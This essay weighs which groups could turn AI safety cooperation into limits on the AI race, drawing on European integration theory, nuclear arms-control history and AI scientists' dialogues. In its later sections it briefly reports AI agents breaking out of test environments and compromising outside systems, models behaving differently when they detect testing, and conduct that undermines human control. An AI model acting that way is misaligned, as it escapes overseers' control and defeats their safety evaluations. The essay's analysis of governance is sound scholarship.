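# Who could turn AI safety cooperation into limits on the AI race

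## How unions, firms and officials pressed for European integration

AI safety cooperation is shared work on testing, incident reporting, standards and research that aims to make AI systems safer. Even rival states can do a good deal of it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four areas: methods for verifying claims about a system, such as how much computing power went into training it; written protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident; shared infrastructure, such as testing software; and joint evaluations of models. The researchers judge verification and protocols easier for rivals, since work there carries less risk of exposing secrets or strengthening the other side. None of this work by itself limits what anyone may build. According to the paper, the United States shared with the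 Soviet Union in the early 1960s the basic designs of devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Such devices make warheads safer but do not remove them. Capability restraint goes further by setting an agreed or enforced limit on the training, scale, pace or release of more capable AI systems. The obstacle to it is racing, in which a company or state develops AI faster or less carefully than it would otherwise choose because a rival might get ahead.

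Whether safety cooperation could grow into restraint depends in part on who wants restraint and what they can do to bring it about. A constituency is a group with a shared stake in a policy and some means of pressing for it. Possible constituencies for restraint in AI include scientists and their academies, government safety institutes (public bodies that evaluate advanced models), frontier AI companies (the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose models), those companies' employees, and insurers. Political scientists have a theory of how such groups can widen cooperation through spillover, in which cooperation expands from one field into others, or from technical matters into political ones. The theory comes from post-war Europe. Six governments put their coal and steel industries under common management in 1952, and on one reading, unions, firms and the officials of the new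 institutions then pressed those governments into a much wider union. Other scholars dispute most of that reading, and their objections are relevant to any group that might press for limits on AI.

### Haas's mechanism

In 1950 Germany's neighbours feared that it would again dominate coal and steel, which were needed for both war and reconstruction. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed placing both industries under a common High Authority, and two years later France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg formed the European Coal and Steel Community. The High Authority was a supranational body, an institution above states whose decisions can bind them or their firms. Jean Monnet, the French planner who drafted the scheme, expected joint administration of coal and steel to be a step towards political union.

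Monnet did not spell out why one should lead to the other. The political scientist Ernst Haas did. Haas (1958), in *The Uniting of Europe*, studied the Community's first years and described integration as a process in which political actors in several countries shift their loyalties, expectations and activities to a new centre with authority over the existing states. It runs roughly like this:

1. Governments hand power over one sector to a common body.
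2. Firms, unions and workers in that sector find that decisions about their affairs now come from the common body, and they organise at its level to influence them.
3. Some of these groups get useful things from the common body and begin to see their own fortunes as tied to its success.
4. They ask it to do more, and industries outside the sector, seeing the benefits, ask for the same treatment.
5. Officials of the common body, whose own remit grows with each extension, propose the next steps, broker compromises between governments and rally supporters.

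Nobody in this process has to believe in a united Europe. Rosamond (2005) explains in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* that Haas's groups pursue their own interests and turn to the common body because it can supply what they want. Their loyalties change later, through dealing with it. Rosamond also cautions that Haas developed the role of officials less fully in his early texts than later summaries suggest. Haas expanded on it in a 1961 essay, arguing that governments would get beyond the lowest common denominator if they delegated some authority to an institution with an "inherently expansive" mission.

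Haas also saw pressure for integration that did not come from lobbying. Coal and steel affect the rest of the economy, so the civil servants who dealt with the Community for their governments kept finding that they had to harmonise related policies to make the common sector work. In 1963 Leon Lindberg, a political scientist of the same school, defined this process in general terms: an action taken for one goal creates a situation in which only further action can secure that goal, and the further action creates the need for still more.

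Lindberg's logic could also apply to AI. Suppose two governments agree on how to test models for dangerous capabilities and on the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Bucknall and colleagues name such thresholds among the topics on which states could develop shared practice. If a model eventually exceeded that level, the tests would achieve little unless the governments also agreed on a response, such as withholding the model from release. They would therefore feel pressure to extend their cooperation, but they could instead raise the threshold or give up the tests.

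Philippe Schmitter, who worked with Haas, argued that spillover is not automatic and that common arrangements can break down as well as grow. He and Haas had already proposed in 1964 that the outcome depends on background conditions, including how much business the countries do with each other, how bureaucratic their decision-making is, and how well the participants adapt in a crisis.

In 2001 Haas set an even narrower limit, in a passage that Rosamond quotes. He wrote that the theory could explain new political communities only in industrialised countries with strong interest groups and parties, where elites compete for office in a constitutional democracy. He counted the stalling of integration in Latin America as a prediction that came true. The United States meets Haas's conditions, but China does not. A limit on AI would be a much smaller step than a new political community, so this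 does not rule out the analogy, but support for expecting spillover between the two countries would have to come from outside Haas's theory.

Haas had faced another objection much earlier. Charles de Gaulle's presidency had shown in the 1960s that a national leader could bring the common institutions to a halt, and Stanley Hoffmann argued in 1966 that Haas's theory confused low politics with high politics. Governments will pool technical matters, which Hoffmann called low politics, but they will not let technical cooperation carry them into high politics, where they see vital national interests at stake. Haas conceded in 1968 that he had given national sentiment too little weight, but maintained that the idea of the nation could change. On Hoffmann's division, a common format for incident reports is low politics, while a cap on training the most capable models is clearly high politics, because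 governments count those models as a source of military and economic strength.

### The Coal and Steel Community in practice

The sociologist Louis Kriesberg's interviews in Germany in 1956–57 offer evidence on whether the groups in coal and steel behaved as Haas expected. For *German Businessmen and Union Leaders and the Schuman Plan* (1960), Kriesberg interviewed thirty business and union leaders from different regions, ranks, industries and sizes of company, for one to four hours each. He also spoke to twelve people in the High Authority's secretariat and the Community's other branches.

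Support for the Community had grown among union leaders and fallen among business leaders. Of the union leaders whose position he could classify, eight had opposed the Community at first and now favoured it, and three had favoured it all along. Of the business leaders, eight were favourable at the start and generally remained so, five had become less favourable, two had opposed it throughout, and only one, an official of a business association, had become more favourable.

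General views on European unity could not explain this, because the businessmen favoured it more. When Kriesberg made his respondents choose between a West Germany united with Western Europe and a neutral, reunified Germany, the union leaders usually chose reunification and the businessmen tended to choose Europe. Party loyalty could not explain all of it either, although most of the union leaders supported the Social Democrats, who had fought the plan and then fallen quiet. Kriesberg concluded that the Community's effect on each group's working life mattered most. Through the Consultative Committee, which brought together employers, unions, and users of coal and steel, the union leaders helped to shape economic policy at an international level for the first time. Many of them pointed out that the High Authority's first act was to pay for miners' housing. Its studies also showed that German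 workers had a lower standard of living than workers in most of the other five countries, which was useful in wage bargaining.

The businessmen complained of forms to fill in, reports to read and supervision by a new authority. Kriesberg thought they sounded like American businessmen talking about the New Deal. When the Community was set up, the occupation powers ended their limits on German steel production, and the feared attack on cartels proved mild. After that the firms needed nothing more from the High Authority, whereas the union leaders hoped for things it had yet to do. Many of the businessmen favoured further steps towards European union but said that nobody should create another institution with so powerful an executive.

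This evidence supports Haas as far as it goes, since a group organised at the new level, found it useful and asked for more. Kriesberg found that the people most involved in the Community's committees thought best of it. He gave some reason to think that taking part had changed their minds, since neither unions nor business associations chose their national officers for their views on the Community. But the sample is small and German, and the respondents were recalling what they had thought five years earlier. The support was also shallow, as Kriesberg noted that local union leaders and ordinary members cared too little about the Community to put pressure on national leaders over it. That left the national leaders free to approve of the Community, but with no aroused membership to defend it.

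*The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) follows the Community through its fifty years and concludes that it was mainly a "paper tiger". The High Authority could fine firms, withhold funds and forbid investments, but the French government went on controlling domestic steel prices in breach of the treaty, Germany was slow to break up concentrated industries, and Italy kept its exemptions beyond the five years the treaty allowed. Firms had to publish their prices and sell at them, yet the High Authority admitted in a 1954 report that most did not comply. It responded by permitting deviations of up to 2.5 per cent. French and Italian producers challenged this before the Community's Court, which struck it down. Haas had read the 2.5 per cent margin as proof of flexibility, while the economist William Diebold read it as proof that the High Authority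 could not enforce its own rules. Alter and Steinberg's study of the longer period favours Diebold's reading.

They give three reasons for the weakness. The dangers that had prompted the treaty faded without help from the High Authority, because cheap American coking coal arrived and German industry proved unable to dominate. The treaty did not cover the governments' main tools for protecting their industries, such as exchange rates, national regulation and cheap loans. Hardly anyone wanted an open market in steel, since governments were protecting jobs and firms were content to keep their home customers.

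In 1959, with unsold coal piling up across the Community, the High Authority asked the governments to declare a "manifest crisis", the treaty's term for an emergency in which it could impose production quotas. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted its help, but Germany, France and Italy refused and dealt with the glut themselves. In a note added before his article went to press, Kriesberg described the episode as a blow to the High Authority's prestige. He also observed that German union leaders obtained an acceptable welfare programme for displaced miners by working with both their own government and the High Authority. The union leaders had wanted help for miners more than a strong High Authority, and they got that help even though the High Authority was denied the power to impose quotas.

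Alter and Steinberg found that this pattern held for decades. National interest groups used the Coal and Steel Community when it suited them, without any lasting transfer of loyalty to it. They write that "there was no constituency for integration per se", only groups for or against particular policies. When governments agreed the wider European Economic Community in 1957, they extended the scope of cooperation but reduced the authority of the common body, which could no longer fine a state or withhold payments from it. The new Community is therefore a weaker example of spillover than it first appears. Alter and Steinberg credit the Coal and Steel Community with reassuring Germany's neighbours and with leaving a treaty text and a Court procedure that later proved important. Those are achievements of governments and lawyers more than of interest groups.

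The closest thing in this history to capability restraint is the European Community's attempt to limit steel production, because each firm gained by exceeding the limits. From 1974 the world had too much steel. Prices inside the Community fell by 40 per cent in a year, but every mill had reason to keep running because each extra ton still brought in money, and together the mills drove prices down further. The European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's work, tried minimum prices and voluntary quotas from 1977. Competitive producers in northern Italy refused to take part, and some French and German firms cheated with rebates or supposedly accidental extra deliveries. In 1981 governments declared a manifest crisis, and compulsory quotas then covered about 80 per cent of steel products.

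Alter and Steinberg explain why governments granted powers in 1981 that they had refused in 1959. By then everyone accepted that steel demand would not return and that capacity had to be cut. Each government had spent five years on expensive national rescues that failed. Leaders could blame unelected officials in Brussels for the closures. There was also outside pressure, because the United States was accusing European firms of dumping and trade talks treated the Community as a single party. The powers would also be temporary, because the coal and steel treaty would expire in 2002. Industry played a smaller part. The steelmakers had formed a common association, Eurofer, in 1976, and the Commission strengthened it by agreeing to negotiate quotas only through it, so officials did much to build the constituency they bargained with. Compliance stayed patchy as governments kept bailing out their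 own mills.

When steel slumped again in the early 1990s, firms in Italy, Spain, Portugal and eastern Germany asked the Commission to step in once more. These firms had experience of collective management and wanted more of it, but the governments refused because most of them by then preferred free markets.

### The quarrel over the single market

The best case for Haas's theory comes from the 1980s. In 1986 the member governments approved the Single European Act, which restricted the national veto and included a programme to remove the remaining barriers to trade inside the Community by 1992. Integration had seemed stuck for two decades, so the Act surprised most observers, and scholars who had dismissed spillover reconsidered it.

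Sandholtz and Zysman (1989) argued in *1992*, an article published while the programme was under way, that American economic decline and the rise of Japan had forced European elites to rethink their position. They attributed the form of the response to the Commission's leadership, the backing of a transnational business coalition, and changes in domestic politics, where national economic strategies had failed and the left had changed its mind about markets. They also documented close working relations between business and officials. The head of UNICE, a federation of more than thirty industrial associations, told a journalist that nine-tenths of its work was a regular and invisible exchange of ideas between its experts and the Commission's civil servants. Sandholtz and Zysman thought the most important spillover from the early treaties was probably the Commission itself, a permanent advocate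 of further integration and a permanent place to pursue it.

Salén and Ballor, in *Business Forums and Industrial Policy*, trace how the Commission, worried by foreign competition, itself organised groups of business leaders to advise it in the 1970s and 1980s. These included a "Big 12 Roundtable" of technology firms, and the Commission built research programmes around them. As with Eurofer, officials helped to create the constituency that then supported their policies. Haas's sequence allows for this, since officials rally supporters in it too, but support from groups that officials organised is weaker evidence of independent demand.

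*Negotiating the Single European Act* (Moravcsik, 1991) uses historical evidence to argue that the Act resulted from bargains between Britain, France and Germany, not from an alliance of the Commission, the European Parliament and business groups. One essential precondition was that the three governments' economic policies had converged after France abandoned its earlier course, which made their aims compatible.

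In *A New Statecraft?* (1999), Moravcsik later tested the claim about officials more broadly, on the five largest negotiations in the Community's history: the Treaty of Rome in the 1950s, the common agricultural policy in the 1960s, the European Monetary System in the 1970s, the Single European Act, and the Maastricht Treaty in the 1990s. He complained that studies praising officials picked successful talks in which officials had been active, then assumed that their activity had caused the success. These studies seldom asked whether some government would have made the same proposal or struck the same compromise anyway. National governments had millions of employees, long diplomatic experience and ample information, so he thought it unclear what a few thousand officials in Brussels could add.

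He concluded that they usually added nothing and that their interventions were mostly "late, redundant, futile, and sometimes even counterproductive". Monnet, whom admirers credit with the Treaty of Rome, at first opposed the common market at its centre and worked instead for an atomic energy agency that never became important. He organised socialist politicians and trade unionists to build support, but the critical backing came from businesses, farmers and conservative parties. In 1965 Walter Hallstein, the Commission's president, ignored warnings and tried to link the farm agreement to central financing. De Gaulle responded by boycotting the institutions for six months. Governments gained an informal right of veto over vital interests, and Hallstein lost his post.

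The Single European Act was the one exception among the five. Moravcsik granted that supranational officials had played a part in it that governments could not fill. He called their influence secondary and thought it made the agreement more efficient without changing who gained from it, but this was still more than he had allowed in 1991. He explained it by conditions inside states. A group that would benefit from an agreement may not yet have organised, ministries may listen only to the established industries they deal with every day, or a package may span so many departments that no single official sees the whole. Outsiders with contacts in several countries can then find support that governments have overlooked, though usually only for a short time, because governments catch up. The single market met these conditions because it was a highly technical package that appealed to a new constituency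 of multinational firms, whereas the farm and monetary talks involved long-established lobbies and ministries.

Sandholtz and Zysman show that business and the Commission wanted the same programme, worked on it together and were active before and during its adoption. They studied only one case, which succeeded, so they cannot show that governments would have failed to act without business and the Commission. They also admitted that they had not fully separated the effect of coalitions from that of institutions. Moravcsik's comparison is stronger on that point, because he asked at each stage who else was already doing the work. But the five negotiations he studied all ended in agreement, and they leave out cases in which states backed out, such as the defence community that France rejected in 1954. He also considered only the major treaty bargains, and said that daily administration, where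 officials have formal powers, would need a different analysis.

Moravcsik doubted that officials in Brussels moved governments, but he accepted that farmers, manufacturers and conservative parties did. In his account, national interest groups largely determine the position each government brings to negotiations. Haas thought these groups exerted influence through the common institutions, while Moravcsik thought they did so through their national governments. The national route matters more for AI than it did for European integration, because the supranational one hardly exists. The closest equivalent to the High Authority is the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models sold in the EU. No such body stands above the United States and China, whose officials meet to discuss AI as representatives of two sovereign states. Moravcsik did find that outsiders could make a difference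 for a while when an issue was new, its regulation cut across departments, and many of the people with a stake in it had only begun to organise, all of which is true of AI.

### Four questions to put to each group

The European record suggests what to ask of scientists, safety institutes, companies, employees and insurers.

A group has an incentive, in the sense used here, if it gains or avoids losing something when restraint itself is adopted, not only when more safety work is done. The German union leaders gained housing money, wage studies and seats on a committee, all of which they could have had without a High Authority strong enough to impose quotas. Similarly, an organisation that tests AI models gains from more tests, whatever governments do with the results. The steelmakers of the late 1970s had a more direct interest in limits because overproduction was ruining their prices, but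 the efficient mills in northern Italy, which could sell everything they made, stayed out. An AI company that believes it is ahead, or could be, is more like those mills than the struggling ones.

Leverage is what a group can withhold, grant or impose that decision-makers need or fear. A group can sincerely want limits on the AI race and still have no leverage over ministers or chief executives. The officials in Moravcsik's cases had no votes, money or means of coercion in the treaty talks, so they had to rely on ideas and information, which governments usually had plenty of already. The High Authority could impose fines and make loans, but in practice only as far as governments allowed. Eurofer had more to bargain with, because the quotas depended on its members' output.

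*Does the group have members in both rival states who can act together?* The groups Haas studied met in common institutions, and Kriesberg thought that hearing French and union complaints had softened German suspicions of unfair treatment. European farmers had formed transnational organisations by 1949, nearly a decade before the common market, but Moravcsik reports that their cooperation broke down along national lines as soon as the subject was farm prices, on which their interests conflicted. For AI, the equivalent subject is who would have to slow down, and by how much. Even if American and Chinese experts agree on how to test a model, they might not agree on that. If a group is present in only one country, its government can always answer that the rival will not stop.

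*Can the group act against its own government?* Many German union leaders disliked the Schuman Plan in 1950, but they expected Chancellor Adenauer to get it through and thought it better to help draft the treaty than to be left out. French manufacturers who bought steel wanted an open market that would bring them cheaper supplies, but their government kept its price controls and they did not get them. Firms did sue in the Community's Court, often over practices that favoured competitors in another member state. German steelmakers, for example, fought for five years over Italy's unpublished trucking rates. All of these groups could at least organise, publish and sue safely, which is part of what Haas meant by limiting his theory to constitutional democracies. Chinese scientists and companies lack that protection. When they support limits on AI, outsiders have to ask whether they would still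 do so if the Party leadership decided against limits, and how anyone abroad would know.

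## Scientists' dialogues, academies and official scientific panels

American and Chinese AI scientists already meet to discuss the dangers of advanced systems, and some sign the same statements. Of the groups that might support restraint, they come closest to having members in both rival states who act together. But they control no votes, and most of them own neither the leading models nor the chips used to train them. Like Moravcsik's European officials, they have little to offer besides ideas and information, so their influence depends on knowing something that governments need and cannot easily learn from their own staff.

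### How experts without formal power influence governments

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the essay that opens a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, gave the standard account of how this happens. He is Ernst Haas's son, and like his father he looked for sources of cooperation other than the balance of power. He called a group of this kind an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share four things:

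1. principled beliefs that give them a reason to act;
2. beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, from which they work out what each policy would do;
3. criteria, set within the group, for judging whether a claim is sound;
4. a common policy aim, which they pursue in the conviction that people will be better off for it.

An interest group differs from an epistemic community because its members may share values and a policy aim without sharing any view of causes. In the dispute over whaling, for example, cetologists argued from what they knew about whale populations, while the industry's managers and environmental campaigners argued for what they wanted. Peter Haas expected experts to withdraw from a debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, which an interest group would not do. Economists, as a profession, have common training but no common programme, so they are not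 an epistemic community, although the Keynesians among them might be.

Ministers have rules of thumb for judging a rival's intentions, but none for judging what a refrigerant gas does to the ozone layer. They often don't notice how little they understand until a crisis, which is sometimes a scientific finding reported in the newspapers. They then ask experts for advice. The experts narrow the choices by explaining what causes the problem, who would gain or lose from each response, and which responses would fail. Some take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their influence outlasts the crisis. If colleagues abroad hold the same beliefs and advise their own governments, several states come to see their interests in compatible ways.

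Leaders can also use experts for their own purposes. Peter Haas describes some leaders who want a scientific justification for a decision they have already made, or someone to blame if it goes wrong, and others who cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait. He thought experts recruited for such reasons sometimes carried policy further than the leaders had intended, though he also saw limits to their influence. Ikenberry's study of the post-war economic settlement, in the same issue, suggested that agreement among experts mattered only in areas removed from political struggle. This is close to Hoffmann's distinction between low and high politics.

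Peter Haas disagreed with his father, Ernst, about whether outsiders can tell if the experts are right. Ernst thought the experts tested their beliefs against a reality that others in policy could also check. Peter claimed only that the experts had their own tests, and doubted that outsiders could apply them. On Peter's view, a minister who hears opposite conclusions from two groups of eminent scientists has to choose between them on other grounds.

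Most later research does not show how often experts succeed. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes it for focusing narrowly on groups of scientists and single cases. Studies of cases chosen because experts were prominent in them have the same defect that Moravcsik found in studies of European officials.

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) is the study most relevant to a race between rivals. It examines the Americans who developed the idea of arms control in the 1950s. They argued that enemies could remain enemies and still agree on limits that made nuclear war less likely. The group included physicists from the wartime laboratories and economists such as Thomas Schelling, who applied game theory to nuclear threats. Jerome Wiesner, a leading member, came to support arms control while directing the staff of an official study of American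 defences. The study convinced him that no amount of spending could protect the population in a nuclear war as long as the Soviet Union tried to match it. The President's Science Advisory Committee then gave Wiesner and like-minded scientists direct access to the White House.

Their reasoning implied, surprisingly, that missile defence is dangerous. If each side refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate, a shield against missiles threatens the other side's ability to retaliate and gives it a reason to build more missiles. American negotiators took up this argument, which civilians had worked out, and Soviet officials gradually came to accept it. It became the basis for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences on both sides.

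Adler stressed that this community was national. Its ideas reached Moscow largely because the American government adopted them as the basis for negotiation. It was also less united than Peter Haas's definition suggests, because it was a coalition of factions with common opponents. Some of those opponents believed that a nuclear war could be fought and won, and most senior officers thought the new theories odd, since they seemed to imply that the United States should not even aim at Soviet forces. The experts needed the government to make a political choice to prefer their advice, but they did not need to convert the doubters.

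### Pugwash and the seismic stations of 1986

Scientists from the two blocs had by then been meeting for years. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They are the best-known early example of a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from rival states, some of whom advise their governments.

Nuclear testing was one of their main subjects, and the obstacle to a ban was verification. From far away, a small underground explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake. In 1962 scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed automatic seismic stations inside each country. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy, but the two governments could not agree on how many inspections should accompany the stations. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet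 nuclear arms race*, recall that the Americans wanted up to five a year at the sites of suspicious tremors and the Soviet government refused. The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and both sides kept testing underground.

Velikhov, the subject of their article, was a plasma physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on weapons technology, knew American physicists through Pugwash and its Soviet-American study group, and had been a friend of Mikhail Gorbachev since their student days. When Ronald Reagan announced his plan for a missile shield in 1983, Velikhov founded a committee of Soviet scientists to argue against such weapons. The Federation of American Scientists, a disarmament group founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project, sent its leaders to Moscow to meet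 the committee.

Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and announced that summer that the Soviet Union would unilaterally stop nuclear testing. In October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov told Frank von Hippel, the Federation's chairman, that Moscow would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, was already proposing stations around the test sites of both countries. In May 1986 Velikhov helped to organise a meeting in Moscow, where he signed an agreement for the Academy and the NRDC's chairman signed for the American side.

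Velikhov urged the Americans to come within about a month, although a Soviet team would have to wait much longer to work in the United States. An American seismologist, Charles Archambeau, recruited the visiting team, and Mikhail Gokhberg of the Academy's Institute for Physics of the Earth did most of the daily work on the Soviet side, according to Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*. Members of the Politburo strongly opposed this one-sided openness, but by July the Americans were taking measurements less than 200 kilometres from the test site. On 8 August Representative Edward Markey showed the first seismogram on the floor of the House of Representatives. The House voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet moratorium continued.

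Despite the vote, the provision did not become law that year, the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The last Soviet test took place in October 1990 and the last American one in September 1992. In 1992 Congress passed a law that allowed up to fifteen more tests for safety and reliability and required testing to end by October 1996, provided other countries had stopped. The Clinton administration decided it needed none of the fifteen. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in September 1996. It has never come into force, because the United States and eight other countries have not ratified it, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since 1996.

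Six years passed between the seismograms and the American halt, during which the Soviet Union dissolved. How much credit the scientists deserve is still disputed. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to study Soviet decisions on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. He concluded that scientists and activists working across borders at times played a crucial role in moving Moscow towards moderate responses, because they supplied a closed society with information and ideas. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book in *Physics Today*, contrasted this with the popular view that Reagan's military spending forced the Soviet Union to give way. He noted that officials in both capitals tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs, and that Gorbachev's moratorium did not come from the Soviet defence or foreign ministry.

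The order of events supports a modest claim for the scientists' influence. Gorbachev stopped testing nine months before the NRDC agreement was signed, so the agreement cannot explain his decision, though years of talks with people like Velikhov may have helped prepare it. The project did answer the American objection that nobody could verify a test ban, with data that a congressman could cite. Von Hippel and his co-authors go further and call Velikhov instrumental in ending the nuclear arms race, but they were his friends, took part in the events, and were writing in his memory.

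Scientists had different access in the two capitals. In Moscow almost nobody outside the leadership could reach it, but one adviser Gorbachev trusted could get a foreign team into Kazakhstan against the wishes of much of the Politburo. In 1989 Velikhov and the NRDC got access to a real Soviet warhead on a cruiser in the Black Sea to test ways of detecting one, although the scientific head of the weapons programme objected. In Washington anybody could testify or find a sympathetic senator, as Velikhov himself did in 1983, but changing policy required majorities in both houses and the president's agreement. Evangelista called this the paradox of state strength in a 1995 article, because a centralised state is hard for outsiders to enter but can act quickly on their advice once they are in. He also found that when Soviet politics opened up, the scientists' opponents gained a hearing too, and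 the scientists' influence declined.

Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, summarises his own research on how protest affected American policy and finds a similar limit. Outside pressure could put a subject on the agenda. Public alarm about fallout pushed Eisenhower to give a test ban priority over the ideas he preferred, and the nuclear freeze campaign brought Reagan to the negotiating table sooner than he had planned. Once serious talks began, outsiders had little effect on the terms. They could help again at the end, when a president needed the Senate to ratify the agreement.

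The seismic project also depended on an instrument that both sides trusted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements, which experts can check against objective standards. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for instance, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in advance. Research into the internal workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that the whole field would accept as conclusive.

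That objection is strong against limits on a model's capabilities but weaker against limits on the computing power used to train it, because chips and electricity are physical and developers need them in large quantities. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and finds that several treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium for this reason. Measuring computing power would still reveal little about how dangerous the resulting model was.

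### What AI scientists have asked for

The closest counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its founders include Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, the participants called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines for AI systems in a statement that Geoffrey Hinton also signed. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, take actions that unduly increase its own power, or be able to consistently mislead its makers about whether it could cross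 the other lines.

Most of these lines concern what a system can do, even if it never does it. A developer who took them literally would have to avoid building certain capabilities, or at least keep any model that had them from being used. The Beijing signatories also wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and to be able to halt dangerous ones. These proposals amount to full capability restraint, and prominent scientists from both rival states signed them.

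The signatories could not enforce it, though, and created no body to decide when a model had crossed a line. In 2026 AI agents broke out of poorly secured test environments and compromised outside systems. Whether that crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks depends on how much harm counts as a violation, and nobody has the job of deciding.

At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the participants proposed three measures that limits would need: agreements between states on how to respond to AI emergencies, a requirement that developers show a model is safe before deploying it if its capabilities exceed set thresholds, and independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they again called for red lines that others could verify, this time on the behaviour of AI systems. Limits on behaviour are easier to accept than limits on capability, because a developer can still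 build a model that is able to do something dangerous and promise that it will not. They are also harder to check, because a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

The broadest agreement between the two sides is about research. In May 2026 Singapore hosted its second scientific exchange on AI safety, and the new edition of the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out the results. More than a hundred people from thirteen countries contributed. Five of the fourteen steering committee members work for Chinese organisations, including Yao, Zhang and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Zhou Bowen. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Officials from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes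 and the European AI Office took part, as did researchers from an academy under China's industry ministry, but the list of contributors includes no American government body.

The 2025 edition sorted research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment. The new edition adds a fourth area, the resilience of society, because growing misuse has shown that prevention alone will not be enough. It calls for better defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models that anyone can download, and tests that still work when a model recognises them. It says that behaviour that undermines human control is already a major challenge to safety testing, and notes that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems.

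They also say they have written a research agenda and "not a policy document". So many rivals could sign it, they explain, because sharing safety research serves every party with little or no competitive disadvantage. Agreement on those terms is poor evidence that the signatories would accept limits, which would require at least some of them to give up a great deal.

The agenda contains one route to limits, because its priorities include research on "clear, operationalizable red lines" for capabilities that would let a system escape human control. If that research succeeded, governments would have a measurable threshold and, on Lindberg's logic, a reason to agree on a response. The contributors leave policy to others, but they concede that better methods are not enough. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers will not adopt them without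 stronger incentives and accountability.

In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, went further than the Singapore contributors on enforcement but not on capability. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register, eventually public, of serious security incidents. They also wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first and to submit to independent oversight. They argued that voluntary promises were insufficient. A month earlier, six American companies had signed an accord at the White House that had no formal means of enforcement.

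A binding containment standard could slow AI development, although it would not by itself limit how capable a model may be. A company that could not meet the standard would have to stop testing the model until it could, and an agent without a network connection can do less. The effect would depend on whether the international body had the authority to refuse approval. If it could only publish standards, companies could treat them much as French steelmakers treated the High Authority's price rules.

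These documents suggest that a narrower request attracts a wider group. Red lines on capability drew a small circle of eminent people, while the research agenda drew employees of the companies that a limit would bind. The documents move over time from limits towards research and containment, but their signatories and occasions differ too much to conclude that scientists have retreated from limits, and Bengio and Hinton have supported both kinds of request.

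### Academies and official panels

Scientists can also work through national academies, which have official standing and were already involved in nuclear arms control. In 1982 Velikhov became chairman of a Soviet Academy committee whose task was to talk to the arms control committee of the American National Academy of Sciences. The 1986 agreement carried weight partly because a state academy had signed it on the Soviet side, while the American party was only a private organisation.

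That inequality persists because academies in the two countries differ in their relation to the state. The US National Academies are private bodies chartered by Congress. They elect their own members, and federal agencies commission and pay for many of their studies, which often end in recommendations. Britain's Royal Society also elects its own fellows and takes public money, but sets its own agenda. The Chinese Academy of Sciences answers to the State Council, China's cabinet, and runs a large network of research institutes. Its members elect new academicians, but the government chooses its president. An American academy can therefore tell its government something unwelcome more safely than a Chinese one can, while a Chinese academy's support for a proposal is better evidence of what the state will tolerate. Whether Chinese scientists can change the state's views depends on their access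 to the leadership in Beijing, which can't be judged from formal structure alone.

After the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, the British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, with Bengio as chair. About thirty governments, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated experts to an advisory panel, and independent researchers wrote the text. The report assesses the evidence on general-purpose AI's capabilities and risks, and on how well the known safeguards work. Its mandate excludes policy recommendations.

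In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a panel with a similar mandate, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. They are to write an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report and present it to a yearly dialogue between governments.

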